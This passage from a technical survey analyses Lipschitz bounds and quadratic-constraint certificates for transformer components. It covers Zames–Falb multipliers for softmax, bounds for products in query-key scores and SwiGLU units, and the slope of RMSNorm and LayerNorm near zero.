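| 18 | 524 | 22,842 | not given | 84,384 |

The product of norms uses only the fact that MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz. The bound it gives is 14% larger than the bound from the group constraints at two layers and 3.7 times as large at eighteen. The best bound for the deepest network is still 44 times the largest sampled gradient.

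### Linking copies of one function

So far, each copy of a function has had its own constraint. But an attention head applies the same softmax to all n rows, and a layer in a feedback loop applies the same function to successive inputs. When that function is the gradient of a convex function, its repeated use gives further inequalities.

Let f be the gradient of a convex function F. Convexity means that F lies above each of its tangents:

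F(y) ≥ F(x) + ⟨f(x), y − x⟩.

Take points x₁, …, x_m, apply this with x = xᵢ and y = xᵢ₊₁, and return to x₁ after x_m. When we add the m inequalities, the values of F cancel, and

Σᵢ ⟨f(xᵢ), xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁⟩ ≥ 0.

This property is cyclic monotonicity. With two points it is ordinary monotonicity, ⟨f(x) − f(y), x − y⟩ ≥ 0. Every permutation consists of cycles, so the inequality also holds when each xᵢ is paired with x_π(i) for any permutation π. For softmax rows, ⟨pᵢ, sⱼ⟩ is the average score of row j under the attention weights of row i, so permuting the weights among rows cannot raise the total Σᵢ⟨pᵢ, sᵢ⟩. For example, the score rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) total 2.49 with their own weights and 0.66 with the weights exchanged.

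Because softmax also has Lipschitz constant β/2, the tangent inequality gains an extra term, (1/β)‖f(y) − f(x)‖². Adding around the cycle now gives

Σᵢ ⟨pᵢ, sᵢ − s_π(i)⟩ ≥ (1/β) Σᵢ ‖pᵢ − p_π(i)‖²,

which for two rows is exactly the co-coercive inequality. Nonnegative combinations over all permutations produce the general form

Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ ⟨pᵢ, sⱼ − (2/β)pⱼ⟩ ≥ 0,

where M has no positive entry off the diagonal and all its rows and columns sum to zero. Such finite matrices are exactly the nonnegative combinations of matrices I − P with P a permutation, a fact that Su, Seiler and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity and Sufficiency of Discrete-Time O'Shea-Zames-Falb Multipliers*, extend to infinite sequences.

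These links only work between copies of the same function. In a model that generates text, row i has only i scores, so different rows pass through softmax functions of different sizes, and only rows of equal length, from different heads or layers, can be linked. This restriction disappears in models where every token attends to all tokens.

For a signal v(0), v(1), … that passes through one layer, the natural permutation is a delay. Assume that f(0) = 0 and that the signal has finite energy, meaning that the sum of ‖v(k)‖² over all times is finite. The tangent inequality at v(k) and v(k − τ), summed over all k, again cancels the values of F. Averaging over delays with weights h_τ ≥ 0 that add up to at most 1 gives

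Σₖ ⟨f(v(k)), v(k) − Σ_τ h_τ v(k − τ)⟩ ≥ 0.

This is the Zames–Falb inequality. Because τ can be negative, the multiplier may also use future values. Turner (2021), in *Zames-Falb Multipliers*, derives the scalar version for continuous time by the same steps. He also treats odd functions, those with f(−x) = −f(x). For these, F is even, so −v(k − τ) can replace v(k − τ), and the h_τ may have either sign as long as their absolute values add up to at most 1. Softmax minus 1/n vanishes at equal scores and is odd for two keys, where its first entry is half the tanh of half the score gap. With three keys it is not odd. For a large c, the scores (c, 0, 0) move the first weight up by almost 2/3, but (−c, 0, 0) moves it down by less than 1/3. For rows of three or more keys, the h_τ therefore have to be nonnegative.

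In *Phase limitations of Zames-Falb multipliers*, Wang, Carrasco and Heath (2017) state the resulting stability test for a scalar function with slopes in [0, k] in feedback with a stable linear system G. The loop is stable if some M(z) = 1 − H(z) makes the real part of M(1 + kG) positive at every frequency. The coefficients h_τ of H must have h₀ = 0 and an absolute sum below 1, and none may be negative unless the function is odd. According to *Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (2018), no wider class of time-invariant multipliers preserves positivity in discrete time, where positivity means that the inner product of the multiplied input and the output is never negative. Su and colleagues could not settle whether every loop that is stable for all bounded monotone functions has such a multiplier.

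### Why the function has to be a gradient

Zames and Falb conjectured in 1968 that their inequality holds for every monotone vector function with bounded gain. Safonov and Kulkarni (2000), in *Zames-Falb multipliers for MIMO nonlinearities* (MIMO means multi-input, multi-output), showed that it needs a further restriction. It is enough for the function to be the gradient of a convex function, or for the multiplier to be a real-valued function of frequency.

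A 90-degree rotation of the plane shows what goes wrong otherwise. It preserves length and is monotone, since ⟨δ, w⟩ is always zero. If x cycles through the points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the rotation maps each point to the next, so every term ⟨f(xᵢ), xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁⟩ equals −1 and the sum is −4. But a real-valued multiplier gives equal weight to a delay and the matching advance, so its terms combine into ⟨f(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ₊₁), xᵢ − xᵢ₊₁⟩, which ordinary monotonicity makes nonnegative.

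Softmax satisfies the gradient condition because it is the gradient of log-sum-exp. Heath and Wills (2005), in *Zames-Falb multipliers for quadratic programming*, prove the vector inequality in full, including for bounded slopes, and apply it to controllers that solve a small optimization problem at every step. Kulkarni and Safonov (2002), in *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities*, derive the largest time-invariant class of multipliers for repeated scalar functions, meaning copies of the same function. *Stability multipliers for MIMO monotone nonlinearities* (2003) does the same for block-structured vector functions, and Mancera and Safonov (2005), in *All stability multipliers for repeated MIMO nonlinearities*, treat repeated vector functions.

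### Links fail for differences between two runs

A Lipschitz bound compares two runs, x₁, …, x_m and y₁, …, y_m, through the differences δᵢ = xᵢ − yᵢ and wᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f(yᵢ). Cyclic monotonicity applies to all 2m points together, with a matrix M of size 2m. The inequality involves only the differences if M has the form [A, −A; −A, A]. For i ≠ j, both Aᵢⱼ and −Aᵢⱼ are then off-diagonal entries of M, which cannot be positive, so Aᵢⱼ = 0 and only the separate terms Aᵢᵢ⟨δᵢ, wᵢ⟩ remain. If f is odd, off-diagonal entries can be positive, but each diagonal entry must be at least the sum of the absolute values of the others in its row, which also forces Aᵢⱼ = 0.

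The error in LipSDP's off-diagonal multiplier is an instance of this. For two neurons with the same activation φ, the coupling T = [1, −1; −1, 1] corresponds to the expression

2(u₁ − u₂)(q₁ − q₂) − 2(q₁ − q₂)²,

where u holds the inputs and q the outputs. For the actual inputs and outputs of two ReLU neurons, this is never negative. In the ReLU counterexample by Pauli and colleagues, it equals 0 for the inputs (0, 1), with outputs (0, 1), and also 0 for (−1.5, 0), with outputs (0, 0). Only the differences between the pairs, δ = (1.5, 1) and w = (0, 1), give the −3 that refuted the lemma.

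The same numbers also give a counterexample to the time version if each pair is read as two successive inputs to a single ReLU, with zeros before and after. The Zames–Falb sum for a delay of one step, Σₖ f(v(k))(v(k) − v(k − 1)), is 1 for the run (0, 1) and 0 for the run (−1.5, 0). When v and f(v) are replaced by their differences between the two runs, the sum is 0·1.5 + 1·(1 − 1.5) = −0.5.

Kulkarni and Safonov (2002) established this limit for feedback systems in *Incremental positivity nonpreservation by stability multipliers*. *A rolled-off passivity theorem* (2021) explains that large classes of multipliers preserve the positivity of a function but destroy its incremental positivity, so they can rarely be used to show that a loop responds continuously to its input. Stability in Zames and Falb's sense means that inputs of finite energy produce outputs of finite energy, but it doesn't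 require nearby inputs to produce nearby outputs. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) points to a known loop with guaranteed finite gain in which small input changes cause significant output changes.

The incremental slope constraint has the same matrix as the pointwise sector constraint, so for the clipping loop of Megretski and Rantzer, the calculation that proved stability for gains up to about 8.12 also proves that two runs stay close. The Zames–Falb proof establishes stability for every positive gain, but it does not show that two runs stay close.

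In *Incremental Gain Computation and Regulation of Discrete-time Positive Luré Systems*, Miller (2025) warns that such multipliers can produce invalid certificates for differences, and he avoids them with linear programming. His method requires each output change to be bounded by a weighted sum of the absolute input changes. It also assumes that all matrices in the system have nonnegative entries, whereas trained weight matrices have entries of both signs. Softmax satisfies such a bound with every coefficient equal to 1/4 for β = 1, but when 1,000 scores each change by up to 0.1, the bound allows a single attention weight to change by as much as 25.

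Links between steps remain valid when the reference run y is constant, because f(y + δ) − f(y) is then the same function of δ at every step, and that function is again the gradient of a convex function. Zames–Falb multipliers can therefore prove that a loop containing softmax returns to an equilibrium. They can link the same row at different times, but not different rows, because the rows' scores at the equilibrium generally differ. In a comparison of a text with a slightly altered copy, the reference scores also differ from row to row, so each softmax row keeps only its own weight.

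## Products of signals: query-key scores and gated units

Softmax satisfies its quadratic constraint for every row of scores. No comparable constraint holds for the three products in a transformer block.

### No global constraint limits a product

Take two real numbers u and v and their product w = uv. The quadratic constraints used so far are homogeneous, meaning that every term is a square or a product of two signals, with no linear terms and no constant. For u, v and w the general form is

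au² + bv² + 2d·uv + 2w(eu + fv) + cw² ≥ 0.

Suppose that this holds for all u and v. Replacing u and v by tu and tv, for any real number t, turns w into t²w, and the inequality becomes

t²(au² + bv² + 2d·uv) + 2t³w(eu + fv) + t⁴cw² ≥ 0.

If c is negative, the last term dominates for large t and the inequality fails. If c is zero, the middle term dominates and changes sign with t, so e and f must both be zero, which leaves no term containing w. If c is positive, every sufficiently large w satisfies the inequality for given u and v. The constraint therefore never puts an upper limit on the size of w.

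A homogeneous quadratic constraint that holds for every triple (u, v, uv) holds for every triple of numbers, so it excludes nothing. Let x, y and z be nonzero, and let u = z/y and v = z/x. Multiplying (u, v, uv) by xy/z gives (x, y, z). Scaling a triple multiplies a homogeneous quadratic expression by the square of the scaling factor, so its sign stays the same. For example, (1, 1, 100) satisfies the constraint even though 1·1 is not 100, because it is a hundredth of (100, 100, 10,000), which is a valid product.

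If the quantity to be bounded contains w², that term has a positive coefficient on the diagonal of the LMI matrix. The available constraints can only add to that coefficient, so no choice of weights makes the LMI feasible.

Products that share a factor satisfy some homogeneous equations. When attention multiplies a value vector v by one weight p, the result w = pv points along v, so wᵢvⱼ = wⱼvᵢ for every pair of coordinates. These equations leave the length of w free. Fluid dynamics has a similar case, though it relies on a conservation law that attention lacks. The quadratic term φ(x) in the equations of an incompressible flow moves energy around without creating any, so xᵀφ(x) = 0, a property called losslessness. According to *Regional Stability Analysis of Transitional Fluid Flows* (2021), this is one of the only properties of φ that holds for all states x. It can be enough to prove stability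 when the linear part of the system removes energy by itself. In *Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Transitional Flows using Quadratic Constraints*, Kalur, Seiler and Hemati (2020) correctly determined the flow speed, expressed as a Reynolds number, at which global stability ends.

For differences between two inputs the situation is worse. Let δu, δv and δw be the changes in u, v and w, and let ū and v̄ be the midpoints between the old and new values. Then

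δw = ū·δv + v̄·δu.

If only v changes, by 0.1, the product w = uv changes by 0.1 when u is 1 and by 100 when u is 1,000. Unless δu and δv are both zero, δw can take any value, depending on the midpoints of u and v. So no inequality in δu, δv and δw alone can limit δw, even if it is not quadratic or contains a constant.

### Bounding the factors

If |u| ≤ R, then |w| ≤ R|v|, or

R²v² − w² ≥ 0.

This constraint is homogeneous and has the negative weight on w² that the LMI lacked. If u lies between α and β, the sharper form is (w − αv)(w − βv) ≤ 0. This sector bound treats u as an unknown gain, so a gate with values between 0 and 1 gives the sector [0, 1].

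Such a constraint is local. *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization* (2020) defines the incremental version by naming two closed sets and requiring the inequality for every pair of inputs with one point in each. The certificate must then also prove that the signals stay in these sets. A loop with a single state shows why this can't be avoided. Let

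x⁺ = 0.5x + x².

With u = v = x and |x| ≤ R, the constraint gives |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + R)|x|. If R < 0.5, the state shrinks at every step, so it stays in the region and converges to zero. Convergence to zero does not hold globally, because x = 0.5 is also a fixed point (0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5).

The constraint is loose because it lets u take any value in its interval, regardless of v. For example, if a gate u between 0 and 1 multiplies its complement v = 1 − u, the product w = uv is at most 1/4. The bounds on the factors give only w ≤ u and w ≤ v, which allow w = 1/2 when u = v = 1/2. The constraint is still valid, but it allows values of w that never occur.

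For differences, both factors need a bound. With |u| ≤ R and |v| ≤ S,

|δw| ≤ R|δv| + S|δu|.

To use this in an LMI, we can square it with three weights:

μ₁R²δv² + μ₂S²δu² − λδw² ≥ 0.

This constraint is valid if the matrix [μ₁ − λ, −λ; −λ, μ₂ − λ] is positive semidefinite, which is a linear matrix inequality in the weights λ, μ₁ and μ₂. The solver can therefore choose, for each product, how heavily to weight the change in each factor. For example, μ₁ = μ₂ = 2λ gives δw² ≤ 2R²δv² + 2S²δu².

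Fluid researchers bound their quadratic terms in the same way. In *Regional Stability Analysis of Transitional Fluid Flows*, Kalur and colleagues estimate how large a disturbance can be if the flow is still to return to its equilibrium. They assume a limit on each state separately and bound the individual products, because the usual Cauchy–Schwarz bound on the whole quadratic term is generally not tight. *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops* (2025) uses local incremental constraints for the activations of a network inside a control loop, and also uses a somewhat conservative condition to obtain an LMI.

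### The constant 1 as an extra variable

The impossibility argument relies on homogeneity. If the list of variables includes the constant 1, the product becomes an exact quadratic equation,

w·1 = uv,

and a bound on a factor becomes R²·1² − u² ≥ 0. As with any equality, its weight in the LMI can have either sign. Optimization researchers call this step lifting.

Lifting recovers the exact answer for the gate and its complement. Substituting v = 1 − u into the equation gives w = u − u². Therefore

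w − 1/4 = −(u − 1/2)² ≤ 0,

which proves the true limit of 1/4, half of what the bounds on the factors gave.

Integral quadratic constraints cannot include this constant. In the definition in *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (2026), the filter receives only the input and output of the nonlinear part. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2020), the filter starts at zero and the equilibrium is at zero. If all signals are zero, the filter's output is also zero, so no filter of this kind can produce the constant 1.

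Adding the 1 by hand does not help to prove convergence. A constant signal has infinite energy, and the claim that the other signals die out contains no constant, so the coefficient of 1² in the LMI must be zero or negative. The equation w·1 = uv contributes nothing to this coefficient, and each bound R²·1² − u² ≥ 0 contributes a positive number, so the bounds must have weight zero. The coefficient of 1² is then zero. Because the LMI's matrix has no positive eigenvalue, a zero on its diagonal makes the whole row zero, which forces the weight of w·1 = uv to zero as well. A Lipschitz bound is also a homogeneous claim, so the same argument applies. The lifted equation is useful for claims that contain constants, such as the claim that an input change of length at most 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5.

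Moving the equilibrium to zero does not remove the product either. If u = u* + ũ and v = v* + ṽ, where u* and v* are the equilibrium values, the product is

u*v* + u*ṽ + v*ũ + ũṽ.

The linear terms can join the linear part of the system, but ũṽ remains and needs a bound on one of its factors.

### Query-key scores

The score of a query q and a key k is s = qᵀk/√d_k. For a change in both,

√d_k·δs = q̄ᵀδk + k̄ᵀδq,

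where the bars again mark midpoints. Without limits on the lengths of q and k, the score can respond arbitrarily strongly to a small change, which is also why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, use a bounded version of this step in a paper on reinforcement learning for language models, where they compare partial answers by their internal vectors. They show that the change in qᵀk is at most

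ε(‖δq‖ + ‖δk‖),

where ε is the largest length among the two queries and two keys. RMSNorm supplies the limit on ε. After normalization, a token vector with d coordinates has length at most √d times g, the largest of the learned scale factors. Queries and keys then have length at most √d·g times the larger of the spectral norms ‖W_Q‖ and ‖W_K‖. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector.

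Chen and colleagues consider a single head with d_k = d, so dividing by √d_k cancels the √d. Heads in real models are narrower, which leaves a factor of √(d/d_k). With d = 4,096 and d_k = 64, this factor is 8.

The bound on the factors treats every score as a separate unknown gain, although the scores are strongly related. For 1,000 tokens, a head with d_k = 64 computes a million scores from only 128,000 query and key coordinates. The bound can also miss structure in a single score. If W_Q and W_K are equal, the score of a token with itself is ‖q‖²/√d_k and can't be negative, but the constraint |s| ≤ R‖k‖/√d_k allows both signs.

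The lifted equations √d_k·sᵢⱼ·1 = qᵢᵀkⱼ keep these relations because all scores in a row share the same qᵢ. They also make the LMI large. With 100 tokens and d_k = 64, the queries, keys, scores and constant make up 22,801 variables, so the matrix has about 520 million entries. Even then, the bound need not be exact, since exactly certifying an attention head is NP-hard.

### The SwiGLU bound

A SwiGLU unit with normalized input computes

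W_o[SiLU(W_g z) ⊙ W_v z], where z is the normalized token.

SiLU(t) is t times the sigmoid of t. The gate matrix W_g, the value matrix W_v and the output matrix W_o are the W₁, W₂ and W₃ of the transformer block above, and W_v is unrelated to the values in attention. For large positive t, SiLU(t) is close to t, so the unit multiplies two quantities that both grow with z, and its output grows quadratically. Chen and colleagues note that the derivative is unbounded over all z but bounded on any closed and bounded region. They conclude that a local Lipschitz constant exists but do not calculate it. An earlier paper, *Spike No More* (2023), estimated the derivative for randomly initialized weights, so its estimate applies only at the start of training.

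Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, gives an explicit bound in terms of the weights. His subject is models that apply the same block many times, where the training method has guarantees only if the block has a controlled Lipschitz constant. Write s_g, s_v and s_o for the spectral norms of the three matrices, and r_g and r_v for the row norms of W_g and W_v, meaning the length of the longest row. The map from the token before normalization to the output of the unit has Lipschitz bound

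√d·ω·s_o·(L·r_v·s_g + r_g·s_v),

where L ≈ 1.1 is the steepest slope of SiLU and ω depends on the normalization.

The two terms in the brackets come from the product rule. In the first term, the value stays fixed and the gate changes by at most L·s_g times the change in z. Multiplying this change coordinatewise by W_v z scales its length by at most the largest absolute entry of W_v z, which is at most r_v‖z‖ because each entry is the inner product of one row of W_v with z. In the second term, the gate stays fixed and the value changes by at most s_v times the change in z. The largest absolute gate entry is at most r_g‖z‖, because |SiLU(t)| ≤ |t|. The output matrix multiplies the bound by s_o.

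Both terms contain the factor ‖z‖, which is why the normalization has to come before the unit. Pethick uses the version

z = τx/√(τ² + rms(x)²),

with a fixed number τ > 0. A token with a large rms gives a long z, but changes in x hardly move z. A token with a small rms gives a short z that follows x closely. The product of the length of z and the sensitivity of z to x is largest at rms(x) = τ, where it equals √d·τ/2, so ω = τ/2. Multiplying the separate maxima would give twice as much. This choice of normalization is much gentler than the common one. The same calculation for a gain of 1 and a constant of 10⁻⁶ under the root gives 500√d, compared with √d/2 for τ = 1.

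For a unit with d = 1, τ = 1 and all weights equal to 1, the bound is 1.05, while the true Lipschitz constant is about 0.45. The gap is partly because the bound uses SiLU's steepest slope, which occurs near t = 2.4, but the gate's input never exceeds 1 in this example.

This bound differs from a product of spectral norms because it uses the row norm r, which is never larger than the spectral norm s and can be much smaller for matrices with many more rows than columns. If W has m rows and d columns, with equal row lengths and equal singular values, then r = s√(d/m), which is s/2 for the usual m = 4d. Replacing the row norms with spectral norms would then double the bound. For d = 64, τ = 1 and s_o = 1, the unit has Lipschitz bound 1 if r·s is at most 0.119 for both matrices. This limit shrinks as √d grows, falling to 0.015 for d = 4,096.

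Pethick also derives three other bounds by varying which vector in each term is measured by its largest entry. Two of them replace the bracket with (1 + L)·r_g·s_v and (1 + L)·r_v·s_g, respectively, and the smaller of these never exceeds the original bracket. With r_v·s_g = 2 and r_g·s_v = 1, the original bracket is 3.2 and the smaller alternative is 2.1. All four bounds are equal if W_g and W_v have the same ratio of row norm to spectral norm.

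An LMI can use each row separately, whereas Pethick's formula uses only the longest row. Each row of W_g bounds one gate entry and each row of W_v bounds one value entry, so each hidden neuron can have its own R and S in the constraint for differences, along with its own three weights.

Squared ReLU, an activation that returns the square of ReLU(t), multiplies a signal by itself and has a similar bound. For the layer W₂ReLU(W₁z + b₁)² + b₂ it is

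2s₁s₂(√d·ω·r₁ + β),

where s₁ and s₂ are the spectral norms, r₁ is the row norm of W₁ and β is the largest positive entry of b₁, or zero if there is none. Unlike SwiGLU, squared ReLU acts on each coordinate separately. If a neuron's input never exceeds R, its slope lies in [0, 2R], and the LipSDP theorem applies with one weight per neuron.

Sigmoid gates are easier to bound because their values stay between 0 and 1. If a gate computes the sigmoid of W_a z + b, each of its values changes by at most r_a/4 times the change in z, where r_a is the row norm of W_a. Pethick applies this to attention heads whose outputs pass through such gates. If the ungated heads have Lipschitz bound L_U and outputs of length at most M, the gated layer has Lipschitz bound s_O(L_U + M·r_a/4), where s_O is the spectral norm of the output matrix. This bound uses the row norm of W_a instead of its spectral norm, but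 it still depends on M because bounding the change in a product requires bounds on both factors. In gated state-space layers, M comes from the stability of the recurrence.

### Training under the bound

Pethick tested on synthetic data whether limiting both the row norm and the spectral norm of the weights helps a network fit its task while keeping a good certificate. A fixed SwiGLU teacher network assigned random 64-dimensional inputs to ten classes, and a second SwiGLU network with 256 hidden units learned to imitate it. Pethick compared four optimizers, each of which limited the weight matrices differently. SGD limited the Frobenius norm, Adam limited every entry, Muon limited the spectral norm, and Pethick's method limited both the row norm and the spectral norm.

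The certified radius of a correctly classified test point is the distance the input can move without changing the predicted class. It equals the gap between the two highest class scores divided by √2 times the Lipschitz bound of the trained network. The table gives the highest accuracy and the largest median radius at a given accuracy, in thousandths, after 1,000 training steps. All 256 hidden units are active in the "spread" teacher, and only 8 are active in the "concentrated" one.

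| Limit on the weights | Highest accuracy, spread | Radius at 70% accuracy, spread | Radius at 85% accuracy, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall size (SGD) | 68.8% | not reached | 3.01 |
| Entries (Adam) | 71.1% | 2.52 | 3.26 |
| Spectral norm (Muon) | 77.1% | 3.97 | 5.34 |
| Row and spectral norm | 79.3% | 4.75 | 5.25 |

On the spread teacher, the joint limit gave a radius 1.2 times as large as the spectral limit alone, and the radius was still larger after 3,000 steps (5.04 against 4.10). On the concentrated teacher, the difference was within the variation between runs. The main runs used the teacher's ratio of row norm to spectral norm, which is unknown in practice. However, in a sweep over ratios, the best results were near √(d/m), which depends only on the shape of the matrix.

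All these radii are small. An input of 64 standard normal coordinates has length about 8, so a radius of 0.00475 is about 0.06% of that length. The radii are certified using the SwiGLU bound, so the experiment compares how well each method keeps that bound low. It does not measure how far an input must actually move to change the class.

The spectral limit performs worse because it favors using few rows. Spreading the weight over many hidden units shortens each row and shrinks the activations, while the spectral norm stays the same. With a tight limit, training under the spectral constraint therefore raised the ratio of row norm to spectral norm in the gate matrix to 0.97. In another test, with a teacher of 1,024 hidden units and a tight limit, widening the learner from 256 to 1,024 units left accuracy almost unchanged under the spectral limit (56.1% and 55.3%) but raised it from 68.0% to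 72.9% under the joint limit. With a limit 16 times looser, the spectral method also benefited from the extra width.

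## Layer normalization and RMSNorm near zero

The bounds on query-key scores and SwiGLU units depend on normalization, which limits the length of the vectors that reach them. An LMI that includes the normalization layer needs a constraint for that layer too. RMSNorm, without its learned gain, maps a token vector x with d coordinates to

N(x) = x/ρ(x), where ρ(x) = √(‖x‖²/d + ε).

Common values of the stabilizer ε, the small constant under the root, are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵.

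### The steepest point

The gradient of ρ is x/(dρ), so the quotient rule gives the Jacobian

J = (1/ρ)(I − xxᵀ/(dρ²)).

If the input moves perpendicular to x, the second term of J vanishes and the slope is 1/ρ. If it moves along x, the slope is ε/ρ³, because ‖x‖² = d(ρ² − ε). The slope along x is never larger than 1/ρ, which is largest at x = 0, where J = I/√ε. The Lipschitz constant of RMSNorm is therefore 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶ and about 316 for ε = 10⁻⁵.

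| rms of x | Slope across x, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Slope along x, ε = 10⁻⁶ | Slope across x, ε = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 316 |
| 0.001 | 707 | 354 | 302 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 0.99 | 95.3 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.000001 | 1.0 |

For a token of ordinary size, a change in length has almost no effect on the output, and a change in direction is scaled by about 1/rms(x). The stabilizer ε matters only for tokens whose rms is not much larger than √ε.

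With ε = 0, RMSNorm has no global Lipschitz bound. The inputs x and −x are 2‖x‖ apart and their outputs are 2√d apart, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is 1/rms(x), which grows without limit as x approaches zero.

Even with ε > 0, the global Lipschitz bound is informative only for small input changes. Every output has length below √d, so no two outputs are more than 2√d apart. For d = 4,096 and ε = 10⁻⁶, this distance is 128, and the bound reaches it when the input change has length 0.128, which is 0.2% of the length of a token with rms 1.

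### A co-coercive constraint

RMSNorm is the gradient of the function dρ(x). This function is √d times the length of the vector (x, √(dε)), which has one more coordinate than x, and the length of a vector is a convex function. By the Baillon–Haddad step that applied to softmax, RMSNorm satisfies

⟨δ, w⟩ ≥ √ε‖w‖²,

where δ is the input change and w the output change. For β = 1, the softmax constraint has 2 in place of √ε. The matrix form is

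[δ; w]ᵀ [0, I; I, −2√ε I] [δ; w] ≥ 0.

A short calculation gives a stronger inequality. Take two vectors with lengths a and b and unit directions e and f. Then

⟨ae − bf, e − f⟩ = (a + b)(1 − ⟨e, f⟩) = ½(a + b)‖e − f‖².

Now let the two vectors be (x, √(dε)) and (y, √(dε)), whose lengths are √d·ρ(x) and √d·ρ(y). The extra coordinate is the same in both, so it adds nothing to the left side. On the right side it adds a square, which we can drop. The result is

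⟨δ, w⟩ ≥ ½(ρ(x) + ρ(y))‖w‖².

RMSNorm is therefore steep only between two inputs that are both close to zero. If x has rms 1, then ‖w‖ ≤ 2‖δ‖ for every y and every ε. A certificate for one particular text and its altered copies can use this, because running the model on the text gives ρ(x) at every layer. The LMI can then use ½(ρ(x) + √ε) in place of √ε, with no restriction on the altered copy. A certificate for all pairs of texts has no fixed x, so it has to use √ε unless one can prove that tokens stay away from zero.

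The solver chooses one weight per token for this constraint, and a symmetric matrix T can replace that weight only if T = λI. Far from the origin, J almost erases the part of δ along x. If Tx were not a multiple of x, we could combine a small change perpendicular to x with a large change along x, so that the large change barely affects w but makes ⟨Tδ, w⟩ negative. Every nonzero x must therefore be an eigenvector of T, which is true only if T is a multiple of the identity.

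A claim about one input and the origin leaves much more freedom. N(x) is a positive multiple of x, so

N(x)ᵀT(x − √ε N(x)) = (1/ρ)(1 − √ε/ρ) xᵀTx ≥ 0

for every T without negative eigenvalues. For d = 4,096 that is about 8.4 million free weights instead of one. They can help to prove that a loop returns to zero, but not that two runs stay close.

### Mean subtraction and learned gain

LayerNorm subtracts the mean by multiplying x by P = I − 11ᵀ/d, then applies RMSNorm with the standard deviation σ of the coordinates in place of the rms. The map x ↦ N(Px) is the gradient of the convex function dρ(Px), so it satisfies the same co-coercive constraint. Its output coordinates sum to zero, and adding a constant to every coordinate of x doesn't change the output. Changes in softmax's weights also sum to zero, and softmax is also unchanged by adding a constant to every input, so the equality Σᵢ wᵢ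 = 0 gives the solver the same extra free variables here as it does for softmax. LayerNorm is steepest at every vector with equal coordinates, not only at the zero vector as RMSNorm is.

The learned gain g multiplies each output coordinate by its own factor, and LayerNorm also adds a learned offset. The Lipschitz constant becomes at most maxᵢ|gᵢ|/√ε, but co-coercivity can fail even if all gains are positive. For example, with d = 2, x = (1, 1), negligible ε and gains 1 and 10, a small input change in the direction (3, 1) moves the output of RMSNorm in the direction (1, −1) and the scaled output in the direction (1, −10). The inner product of (3, 1) and (1, −10) is −7, while co-coercivity requires it to be nonnegative. An LMI avoids the problem if the constraint applies to the output before the gain and the gain is multiplied into the next weight matrix, which is possible because both are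 linear.

The constant also depends on how we measure changes. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, bound LayerNorm in the sup-norm, which measures the largest absolute coordinate change. Their bound is maxᵢ|gᵢ|/√ε times (d² − 2)/d, or roughly d times the Euclidean constant. They call it loose and conjecture that a ratio in the proof never exceeds 2(d − 1)/d, which would reduce the factor to less than 4. The conjecture is false for d = 101, where the vector with one coordinate at 1, 45 at 0.1 and 55 at −0.1 has a ratio of 5.5. Equal coordinates are also not the steepest input in the sup-norm, since the slope there is 1.98/√ε, compared with about 2.25/√ε at the multiple of this vector with variance 2ε.

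### Slopes at real activations

*ModHiFi* (Kashyap, Murti and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for pruning trained networks, uses the fact that the map x/‖x‖ has Lipschitz constant 1/r on inputs of length at least r. The proof compares two inputs directly, as the calculation with e and f does. A bound on the Jacobian inside this region would not be enough, because the region is not convex and the line segment between two inputs can pass through zero.

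One paper reports the length of the shortest vector entering each normalization layer of several trained models, measured on 100 samples from the Alpaca instruction dataset. This minimum length ranged from 0.2 to 60 and tended to increase with depth. The paper's formula divides by the vector's length, whereas RMSNorm and LayerNorm divide by the rms, which makes their slope √d times larger. For d = 4,096, a length of 60 corresponds to an rms of 0.94 and a slope of 1.07. A length of 0.2 corresponds to an rms of 0.003 and, with ε = 10⁻⁶, a slope of about 305, almost a third of the global constant.

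Kashyap and colleagues conclude that well-trained transformers are Lipschitz continuous, but the minimum over 100 samples does not bound the activations on other texts. A certificate has to prove a lower bound. This is easy in the first block, because the inputs come from a finite table of token vectors. In later blocks, a residual connection adds an update to x, and the sum has length at least ‖x‖ minus the length of the update. This bound is positive only if the update is shorter than x. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes a minimum length for every input, weight setting and layer. Alternatively, it assumes a stabilizer, and its constants then depend on ε.

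Humphries and Midgley (2026), in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*, trained a small recurrent model with d = 64 on one day of stock-market order data and calculated the sup-norm slope of its LayerNorm layers. The slope was at most 3.9 at inputs that occurred in the data, but about 653 in the worst case, where all coordinates of the input are equal. The slope there is the largest gain times 2(d − 1)/(d√ε). With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a gain of 1 this is 623, so a largest gain of 1.05 would explain the figure.

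Any certificate that starts from a block's raw input would include the factor of almost 170 between the two slopes. Humphries and Midgley therefore certify each block from its normalized input onward, and they do not connect the blocks.

### Growth with depth

The slope of LayerNorm at an input with variance σ² is at most 1/√(σ² + ε), which is below 1 when σ² + ε > 1. In a network with many normalization layers, these slopes multiply, and Than (2025) argues in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* that this makes deep networks less sensitive. In ResNet18, an image classifier with 20 batch normalization layers, Than measured variances that would reduce the Lipschitz bound by a factor of about 10²⁵.

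The argument does not give a global bound for LayerNorm. Than defines the variance term as a minimum over all inputs, and an input with equal coordinates has variance zero, so each layer contributes 1/√ε. The reduction is real on inputs with large variance, but much of it only offsets larger weights. If we multiply the weight matrix before a normalization layer by 10, both its spectral norm and σ grow tenfold, and the layer's output hardly changes.

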